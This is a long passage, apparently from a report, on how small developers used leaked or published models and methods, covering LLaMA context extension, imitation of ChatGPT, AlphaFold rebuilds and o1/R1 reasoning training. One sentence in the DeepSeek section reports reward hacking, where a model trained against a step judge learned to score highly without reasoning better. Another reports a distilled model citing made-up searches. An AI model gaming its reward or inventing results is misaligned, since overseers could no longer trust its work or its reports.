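|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, YaRN | 32,000 tokens | 128 | $375 |
| Llama 2, YaRN | 128,000 tokens | 384 | $1,100 |
| LLaMA, Meta's squeezed positions | 16,000 tokens | 640 | $1,900 |
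| Code Llama, larger base (Meta) | About 100,000 tokens | 6,400 | $19,000 |

Meta trained Code Llama on more text, so the gap partly reflects a different choice about quality. Peng's group says Code Llama used bloc97's method, but Meta gave its version another name and may have arrived at it independently. The link is clearer for Alibaba's Qwen 7B, which used emozilla's variant.

When Peng's group used YaRN to extend the original LLaMA sixteenfold, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 35.7% to 30.0%, so their claim that YaRN had "no downsides" was too generous. With Llama 2 the loss was smaller, between about one and four points. According to *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), methods of this kind, which need little training, fail even at finding one sentence hidden in a long text. Peng's group had reported good results on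 a similar test with a hidden five-digit number, but their main measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word, and a model can do that quite well from nearby text alone. Hobbyists had found a useful starting point for long context, but others still had to do more training to make it reliable.

### "We have no moat"

The Google memo became public on 4 May 2023, after an anonymous person shared it on a Discord server. Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the competition in AI, because open-source developers, whom he called a "third faction", were overtaking both. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

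Sernau's main evidence was the speed of events after the LLaMA leak. Ten days after the leak, Eric Wang had fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA on one gaming card in a few hours. Developers could share adapters without sharing Meta's weights, and could stack improvements. Vicuna, a chatbot from a group of universities, cost $300 to train, and Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100. In a test, people preferred Koala's answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau also thought secrecy was futile because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and learn from what outsiders did with them.

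Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also disagreed in an interview, although he said he had not read it in detail (The Verge, *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*).

The low prices in the memo exclude the largest expense, which was training the base model. The $300 reported for Vicuna covered fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta reported that training that LLaMA model took about 135,000 A100-hours, which would cost nearly $400,000 at the list price above. Open developers were improving quickly on a base model that a large company had paid to train and then released, and they would need another such release to move to a better one.

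Their chatbots were also less capable than they seemed. Later that May, several of the researchers who had made Koala criticized the whole approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Distillation of this kind doesn't require an API account. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

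Tests with right answers gave a different result. Natural Questions asks for facts that appear in Wikipedia:

| Model | Before imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

General imitation of ChatGPT made the models worse at factual questions and did not improve their coding or their MMLU scores. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most conversations. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. This style easily won favorable ratings from crowd workers who did not know the subject and from GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge.

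That last finding also weakens the QLoRA paper's claim that its best chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, as judged by GPT-4. Dettmers and colleagues warned in the same paper that such benchmarks were not trustworthy.

Gudibande and colleagues found that switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations to the training data, and concluded that companies with better base models could keep their lead. They tested only simple imitation methods on models of at most 13 billion parameters, so they did not prove that distillation must fail. Developers later had more success with distillation by training on the written-out steps of reasoning models. Imitation already worked for narrow tasks in 2023, when training on 6,000 questions generated by ChatGPT closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. A small firm that needed a model for one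 job could benefit from this, even if it could not build a general rival to ChatGPT.

### Why papers were not enough

Published papers gave these developers many of their ideas, including LoRA and RoPE. The developers could also have done some of the work without the leak. Dettmers and colleagues tested their 4-bit format on OPT, BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia as well as LLaMA, so any good set of weights might have led them to it. But they did need some weights, as did Gerganov, who had to have a trained model to compress, and Crowson, who had to backpropagate each score through CLIP.

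A more detailed paper could not have replaced the weights. Meta described LLaMA's training data well enough for the company Together to assemble a substitute, RedPajama, which anyone could download. But a hobbyist with the paper and RedPajama would still have had to pay what Meta paid for training. Because Meta had already paid for it and the weights were available, Bloc97 could test a three-line change on a home computer.

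## AlphaFold: results published without code, 2020–2026

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape by experiment is slow and difficult, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind made large advances with a series of programs called AlphaFold, and twice it announced results before releasing the code. Outsiders, mostly university groups and companies much smaller than Google, rebuilt both programs, the first from a conference talk and the second from a detailed paper. In 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from DeepMind, announced a more powerful system and described almost none of its method.

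### AlphaFold 2, rebuilt from a talk

Every two years, research groups enter a contest called CASP, in which they predict protein shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came first in late 2020. DeepMind outlined the system's design at the contest's conference but published no paper or code until the following July. The runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, set out to see whether a group outside a leading AI company could reach the same accuracy.

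Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from the talk:

1. AlphaFold 2 started from alignments, which are tables of related sequences, instead of statistics calculated from them. Two positions that change together over the course of evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.
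2. It used attention, as language models do, to connect distant parts of the chain.
3. It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
4. It then refined the positions of the atoms directly, using a network that gives the same shape whichever way the protein is turned.
5. DeepMind trained all these parts together, by comparing the final shape with the real one.

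The talk did not explain how to connect the parts, so Baek's group tried many designs. A two-track network did considerably better than the laboratory's own contest entry. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates improved it further, because the network could then compare sequences, distances and coordinates throughout the calculation. AlphaFold 2 computed coordinates only after it had finished processing sequences and distances.

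The group called its program RoseTTAFold. By 15 May 2021, less than six months after the contest, it was running in a continuous blind test of prediction servers. Over the next five weeks it beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. On the contest's proteins it clearly beat the other leading entries but not AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues thought hardware might be one reason, since their chips lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole. However, making predictions with RoseTTAFold took little computing power. After a search for related sequences lasting about an hour and a half, one gaming graphics card could predict the structure of a protein of under 400 amino acids in about ten minutes. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single prediction.

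Both papers appeared in July 2021, with code. By saying almost nothing for seven months, DeepMind had kept the best accuracy to itself, but Baker's laboratory had achieved most of the improvement from an outline. Few others could have done so, because the laboratory already had the second-best program in the world. That puts it in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the Goldilocks zone for a scientific idea. Even with the code, less expert users had trouble. *HelixFold* (2022), which presents a more efficient version of AlphaFold 2, notes that most individuals and institutions found the original hard to use in practice.

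### AlphaFold 3 and the open letter

Nature published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues) on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 3, from DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, including drugs. The paper came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a computer can't run, but DeepMind did not release the code or the weights. Instead it offered a free website for non-commercial use, with a limit of ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules.

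Six days later a group of scientists sent Nature a letter of protest. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The scientists complained that nobody could test the program on new drug-like molecules, although its performance on them was one of the paper's central claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

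The daily limit also made some of the published results impractical to check. AlphaFold 3 can produce a different answer from each random starting point, and it did best on antibodies when the researchers chose the top-ranked answer from 1,000 starts. If each prediction on the website used one start, repeating that test for a single antibody would take 100 days.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, and mentioned biosecurity among the considerations. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. According to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company spoke of balancing access for researchers against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was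 using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list that approval took two or three days. Nature's *Addendum* to the paper specifies that DeepMind released the inference code, which runs a trained model. People who wanted to train their own model still had to write the training code themselves.

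### How AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure

The paper describes the method in enough detail to follow:

1. The program divides the molecules into tokens. Each amino acid, or each unit of DNA or RNA, is one token. In other molecules, every atom is a token.
2. It builds a table with a row and a column for every token. Each cell contains 128 numbers about the relationship between two tokens. A network with 48 blocks of layers refines the table, partly by checking tokens in threes. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
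3. It places all the atoms at random, then repeatedly moves them towards a plausible structure, using the table as a guide.

The third step is diffusion, the technique that Stable Diffusion uses to make pictures. To train it, the researchers took known structures, displaced the atoms at random and had the network predict where they belonged:

displaced position = true position + σ × random displacement

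loss = average squared distance between predicted and true positions

σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is small, the network has to correct details such as the angles between atoms, and when σ is large, the atoms are so scattered that it has to predict their overall arrangement. A molecule's orientation is arbitrary, so the program aligns the predicted and true structures before measuring the distance between them.

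Abramson and colleagues called this a relatively standard form of diffusion, and it replaced some of the most specialised parts of AlphaFold 2. That probably made the new program easier to rebuild, since outsiders could use published work on image generators. But diffusion also made the network prone to generating neat structures for parts of a protein that are loose and disordered. The researchers reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, so that the network learned to draw such parts as long loops.

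### The rebuilds

The start-up Chai Discovery released its version, Chai-1, in September 2024, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Protenix, which other developers were testing by June 2025. A consortium of academics and companies released a preview of OpenFold3. Woody Sherman of Psivant Therapeutics chairs the consortium's executive committee, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

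Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of a rebuild in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*. They first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode, then looked for improvements. In one group of layers, the pseudocode omitted a common step that adds a layer's input back to its output. Readers could not tell whether the omission was deliberate, but the program worked better with the step added. They trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, compared with nearly 150,000 steps of 256 for AlphaFold 3, and estimated that DeepMind's training had taken about four times as much computing. A full-sized run still took so much computing that they tested their changes only on smaller models.

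On 541 recently published structures, Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 were about equally good at predicting how proteins fit together and how they bind small molecules, with differences within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because DeepMind had trained it on extra RNA and DNA data.

All the programs sometimes produced physically impossible structures, for example with two atoms in the same place. In a set of physical checks, 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. Wohlwend's group then added a correction to Boltz-1 that steers atoms away from such errors during diffusion. With it, 97% of predictions passed, so the copy outperformed AlphaFold 3 on this measure.

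Antibodies were harder to predict. These immune proteins attach to a particular target and are the basis of many expensive drugs. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a review, reports that AlphaFold 3 predicted 47.9% of them correctly on the FoldBench benchmark, well ahead of the other models. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes a later test that uses 164 newly published structures. The company Aureka compiled this test to evaluate its own model, OpenDDE.

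| Model | Developer | Antibody predictions of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 16.7% |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium | 21.9% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | 25.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | 50.0% |
| OpenDDE | Aureka | 66.4% |

Boltz-1 and Protenix both follow the published design of AlphaFold 3, but one scored twice as high as the other. Whether a rebuild "matches AlphaFold 3" therefore depends heavily on the task.

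In June 2025 the Boltz team went beyond AlphaFold 3 with *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025), a model that also predicts binding affinity, meaning how tightly a small molecule attaches to a protein. A drug that binds too weakly is of little use. The most accurate existing method simulates the atoms, which is too slow for large numbers of molecules. Boltz-2 approached that method's accuracy on standard tests and was more than 1,000 times faster. The team trained it on millions of laboratory measurements from public databases, which others had found hard to combine because laboratories measure differently. Boltz-2 was still slightly behind AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures.

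### Why rebuilding was feasible

The most important training data was public. Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download, and both DeepMind and the Boltz team trained on structures released there before the end of September 2021. EleutherAI, by contrast, could not download GPT-3's training text. AlphaFold 3 was also trained on predicted structures, but other open projects supplied substitutes. Boltz-1 used about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, whose developers had earlier retrained AlphaFold 2.

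An independent attempt at the same problem suggests that the published method was also valuable. While DeepMind was working on AlphaFold 3, Baker's laboratory developed its own general program, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which did not use diffusion. It placed 42% of small molecules correctly, according to the review *Beyond rigid docking*. Abramson and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 far more accurate on a test of this kind. Baker's laboratory was among the best in the field, but it did not get as far without DeepMind's description as the MIT group, which used that description. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different resources.

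Several of the Boltz developers already knew diffusion, the central technique in AlphaFold 3. In 2022 they had published DiffDock, which uses diffusion to fit small molecules into proteins. Some of their co-authors worked at drug companies.

Such groups could afford the computing, but the amount needed is rising. Aureka trained OpenDDE mostly on 400 data-centre chips. At the 2022 list price of $2.93 per chip-hour, 400 chips would cost about $28,000 a day. Its developers tripled the width of the network that refines the table of token pairs, so this part of the model needs about nine times as much computing to run. They also found that models trained with more computing generally did better on antibodies. If that continues, a university group with a good description of a method may no longer be able to afford to train the model.

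### How long academics and companies waited

Academics could use AlphaFold 3 on the website, within its limits, from the first day and on their own machines after six months, but companies could do neither. Chai-1 appeared in September 2024, but Wohlwend and colleagues described its licence at the time as exclusive. They called Boltz-1 the first fully open model with AlphaFold 3's level of accuracy that companies could use. Their preprint is dated 19 November, eight days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights to academics.

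Measured this way, companies waited hardly any longer than academics. However, they were waiting for a substitute, and its quality depended on their needs. A small company studying how drugs fit into proteins had a near-equivalent by November 2024. For antibodies, Passaro and colleagues found that open models were still behind in June 2025. In July 2026 Aureka reported that OpenDDE predicted 70.0% of FoldBench's antibodies correctly. If that is comparable with AlphaFold 3's 47.9%, companies had a better model for antibodies within 26 months.

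The protest letter probably helped academics, because DeepMind promised to release the program only after the criticism began. It did little for companies, which depended on the groups that rebuilt the program. Those groups seem not to have relied on DeepMind's code, since Boltz-1 came out eight days after the code was released, too soon to have built and trained such a model from it.

### Isomorphic's unpublished system

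On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) in a 27-page report. According to an article on Patsnap, the company claims IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's success rate at predicting how proteins bind drugs and antibodies. The company also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than either Boltz-2 or the slow simulations. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* adds that IsoDDE can find places on a protein where a drug might attach, using only the protein's sequence. Outsiders can't check these claims because they have no access to the system.

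The report gives little idea of how IsoDDE works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who develops open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details." He was most impressed by its results on molecules very different from the training data, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had found something new. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company's models were "profoundly different" from other people's and that it had no plans to explain them.

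Outsiders also don't know how much Isomorphic gained from private data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals suspected that such data had helped, pointing out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get unpublished structures from drug firms. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that it had been essential, because his team was still finding improvements with public data. If del Alamo is right, a full description of the method would not be enough to reproduce IsoDDE.

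Five months after the announcement, Aureka released OpenDDE with its weights and training code, under a licence that allows commercial use. In the summary of its report, Aureka claims accuracy on IsoDDE's level, but the results in the report are more modest, with OpenDDE "narrowing the gap" on antibodies. A better way of choosing among OpenDDE's candidate answers may close some of the remaining gap without Isomorphic's secrets. On Aureka's own test, OpenDDE's first choice was acceptable for 66.4% of antibodies, but at least one of its candidates was acceptable for 80.1%.

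OpenDDE covers only part of what Isomorphic says IsoDDE can do. Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online* notes that OpenDDE's developers don't claim to have optimised it for placing small molecules or ranking how tightly they bind. To predict binding strength, a small drug company can still use Boltz-2, which is free but, by Isomorphic's account, less accurate than IsoDDE. Larger companies can work with Isomorphic itself. Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis have signed development deals with Isomorphic, which has made versions of IsoDDE for its work with partners.

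## Reasoning models: a method kept secret and then published, 2024–2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It named the general kind of training it had used, but withheld the details and hid the raw reasoning from users. Outsiders spent the next four months trying to work out the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published its weights and an account of how it was trained. Small developers had the same goal before and after that release, so comparing their results from the two periods gives some idea of how much publication helped them.

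### What OpenAI disclosed

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when a user tells them to think step by step. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of that technique. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

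OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o answered 9.3% of the 2024 questions correctly, o1-preview 44.6%, and the full o1, which the public could not yet use, 74.4%. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each question. Rivals learned from the announcement that the approach worked and that more compute would improve it.

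Independent developers did not learn what OpenAI had rewarded, which algorithm it had used or what problems it had trained on. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, written by the model. OpenAI left the raw reasoning uncensored so that it could check the text for signs of manipulation, and it did not want to show uncensored text to customers. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A competitor could have trained its own model on the raw reasoning, a practice called distillation.

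### Four months of guesses

A group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started at once and reported its progress in October. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, began with eight samples of raw reasoning that OpenAI had published. Harder problems generally had longer reasoning, up to 18,751 tokens for one in mathematics. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where the model changed course. The group guessed that o1 had learned from records of problem-solving that included the wrong turns, and it tried to manufacture such records with a tree search:

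1. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek proposed several first steps for a problem, then several possible next steps after each of those.
2. With three options at each of ten steps, the last layer of the tree would contain 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, steps. A second model therefore judged every step, and the program dropped the bad ones. The free judge that the group tried first struggled with hard problems, so it paid to use o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1.
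3. The program followed a path to the right answer, with detours into some of the wrong branches.
4. GPT-4o rewrote the result as continuous reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the resulting 327 examples raised the mathematics model's score on 500 contest problems from 37.2% to 47.0%. Fine-tuning on only the correct paths, with the mistakes removed, gave 38.6%, so the mistakes were useful. But o1-preview scored 85.5% on the same test. Qin's group was working with a small model and had postponed reinforcement learning, the one technique OpenAI had named.

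In November the group tried distillation instead. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected tens of thousands of solutions from o1, using careful prompts because the raw reasoning was hidden, and used them to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 AIME questions, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The group announced that the model had surpassed o1-preview, but it led by only one question, and OpenAI's figure for o1-preview, 44.6%, corresponds to just over 13 questions. The results table also leaves out the Qwen model's score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the distillation contributed.

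The group fine-tuned another Qwen model on a selection of the same mathematical solutions and tested it on other subjects. Experts rated its answers to planning questions higher than before. But its accuracy on one set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because its answers included made-up results from searches it never ran. Gudibande and colleagues had found a similar weakness in models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

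Huang and colleagues had mixed feelings about distillation, the shortcut they had used themselves. They argued that a distilled model can't surpass its teacher and that researchers who rely on distillation never learn to solve the underlying problem. They also believed that other teams were distilling o1 without admitting it. They graded seven replication attempts for openness out of 100. Their own two scored 76 and 79, and none of the other five scored above 33. They wrote the criteria themselves, but the low scores still suggest that teams could learn little from one another. They did not fully disclose their own distillation either, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

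Larger companies were making faster progress. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with open weights, before the end of 2024. DeepSeek later measured the model's AIME score at 50.0%, about as good as o1-preview at contest mathematics. Small developers could therefore already download a model of that quality, but they still had no good account of how to train one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

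DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from people. Its starting point was V3-Base, a large model that DeepSeek had trained to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training loop:

1. The program gives the model a question from mathematics, coding or logic, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
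2. The model writes 16 separate responses.
3. A simple program checks each one. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs computer code on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does following the required format. The quality of the reasoning earns nothing.
4. The program scores each response relative to the other 15.
5. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the process stable.

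The score in step 4 is:

score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, and that all of them follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

correct response: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.73

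wrong response: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58

If only one response were correct, its score would be 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, no response would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Comparing responses within a group removes the need for that network, which saves a great deal of memory. DeepSeek calls its version of this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

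Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Nobody had taught it to check its work, but the word "wait" became common in its reasoning after about step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". DeepSeek had also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may account for some of the change.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of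 o1.

DeepSeek put the cost of these stages at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of that. The total excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model and, above all, the training of V3-Base. That model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

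This is about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. A small company with investors might have paid for the reinforcement learning, but only if someone else supplied the base model.

DeepSeek also reported methods that had failed. It had tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate one was correct. When a second model judged the steps, the model being trained learned to get high scores without reasoning better. Tree search, which had worked well in Go, did badly because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still make these methods work. The methods were close to what the Shanghai group had spent the autumn on, and a small team that read the paper could decide not to spend its own money on them.

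DeepSeek had already published GRPO in 2024, in the paper that introduced the mathematics model the Shanghai group used. The group could have read the algorithm before o1 came out, but it did not know that such a simple reward, applied at scale to a strong enough model, would be sufficient.

### TinyZero and DeepScaleR

Small teams moved quickly once the method was published. Within about a week of R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, had used the R1-Zero method to train small Qwen models on two narrow tasks, multiplication and the countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. According to the project's page, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them, and anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30. The researchers did not claim to have shown general reasoning ability.

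For DeepScaleR, Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. Training took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, which they valued at $4,500. At the 2022 list price of $2.93 an hour, it would have cost about $11,000. They noted that DeepSeek's exact recipe, settings and software were still unavailable. A later revision of DeepSeek's paper supplied many of the settings.

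The team saved computing by limiting the model to short responses at first and raising the limit as training went on. According to the model's page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the team used 8 chips for the early training and 32 after raising the limit to 16,000 tokens, and finally raised the limit to 24,000.

*DeepScaleR* (Luo, 2025) reports that its small model scored 43.1% on AIME, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 44.6%, slightly above the small model's score. Either way, the result was remarkable for a model that can run on a laptop, though it was limited to mathematics. The team started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, not from an ordinary base model, and that model scored 28.9% in DeepSeek's tests. The team's further training cost $4,500 and raised the score by about 14 points.

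### Distillation after R1

DeepSeek had used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. It also trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, to find out which approach worked better at that size.

| Model with 32 billion parameters | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
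| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's own method | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning a smaller model to copy R1 worked far better than putting that model through R1's own training, and it was also cheap. The examples for this average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the usual rule, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 44 to 65 times as many as Karpathy's nanochat took. At nanochat's prices that is roughly $4,400 to $6,500, although long texts and larger models raise the real cost. DeepSeek spent another $10,000 on chip time to create the examples. Someone with R1's weights could therefore have made a strong reasoning model for perhaps $20,000.

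Two university projects of early 2025 also relied on distillation, fine-tuning Qwen models on reasoning generated by stronger models. Berkeley's Sky-T1, released shortly before R1, used reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ, and the Stanford-led s1 used reasoning from a version of Google's Gemini. Both projects depended on companies whose models showed their reasoning, though not on DeepSeek's recipe.

Huang's group found that OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding o1's reasoning, but hiding it couldn't protect the technique once other companies showed their models' reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so a start-up could build on R1's outputs without the legal worry that came with using o1's.

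DeepSeek's independence from OpenAI is slightly uncertain. The company says it did not deliberately train V3-Base on synthetic text, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 was released. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own version tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a large gain without any leaked reasoning from o1.

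### New skill or existing ability?

Throughout 2025, researchers argued about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason from nothing or only draws out an ability the model gained in pretraining. A small developer mainly needs the method if the first view is right, but also depends on whoever trained the base model if the second is.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each many tries at every problem. The trained versions did better with a single try, but with enough tries the base models solved at least as many problems. This suggested that training had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. In their tests, distillation could add new ways of reasoning. Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* that much longer training let models solve problems their base models missed however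 often they tried.

DeepSeek's evidence fits parts of both accounts. The company reports that it trained V3-Base on a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. When DeepSeek tried the method on two of its earliest candidates, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The scoring formula helps explain why, since training has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. But a model that improves on moderately hard problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally and learn from those too. This could be how extended training eventually takes a model beyond its starting abilities.

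The small projects differ in how much new ability they gave their models. The Shanghai group's 327 examples cannot have contained much mathematics, so they probably helped the model use what it already knew. DeepScaleR strengthened a skill that its model had recently gained through distillation. TinyZero's model learned to search for and check answers in the countdown game. It could presumably already do the arithmetic, and it is hard to say how new the skill was without seeing many attempts by the model before training. The models distilled from R1 are the most likely to have learned something new, because they copied solutions from a much stronger teacher.

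All these projects started with weights that someone else had trained. Even if reinforcement learning does teach new skills, it has done so only in models that had already gone through expensive pretraining.

### Did secrecy fail?

OpenAI's secret lasted about four months, a short time for a laboratory hoping to keep a lead over well-funded competitors. DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics without access to OpenAI's method, and Alibaba had already released a model at o1-preview's level. OpenAI's announcement probably helped them catch up sooner, because it pointed everyone to reinforcement learning.

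Small developers fared differently in the four months before DeepSeek published its method. The best-documented attempt to explain how OpenAI's o1 worked ended up training a model on o1's outputs. Within about a week of DeepSeek's publication, a small team had a working demonstration of the method. DeepScaleR had to wait longer because it needed DeepSeek's weights as well as the idea.

TinyZero is the better test of what the published method was worth. Its Qwen models and GRPO were already public in the autumn of 2024, and the computing cost tens of dollars at most, so someone could have run the same experiment that October. Someone may have done so without announcing it, but the public attempts focused on search trees and step-by-step judges. Money can't explain the delay in this case. Small teams didn't know that a plain reward for right answers was worth trying until a company that could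 afford to find out chose to tell them.

DeepSeek released its method and weights together, so nobody can fully separate their effects. Four months is also too short to show that independent developers would never have found the method themselves. If DeepSeek had not published its method, another group might have done so in the spring. In the meantime, small developers could still have copied Alibaba's QwQ, which would have given them a useful model but little understanding of how to improve on it.

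## How far small developers are behind the frontier, 2023–2026

How far small developers are behind the frontier depends on whether they want to use a model, run one on their own computer or train one from scratch. Most leading laboratories were disclosing less about their training methods when DeepSeek published R1's, but small developers could still download much better models in 2026 than in 2023 because several companies kept releasing weights.

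### How much less laboratories publish

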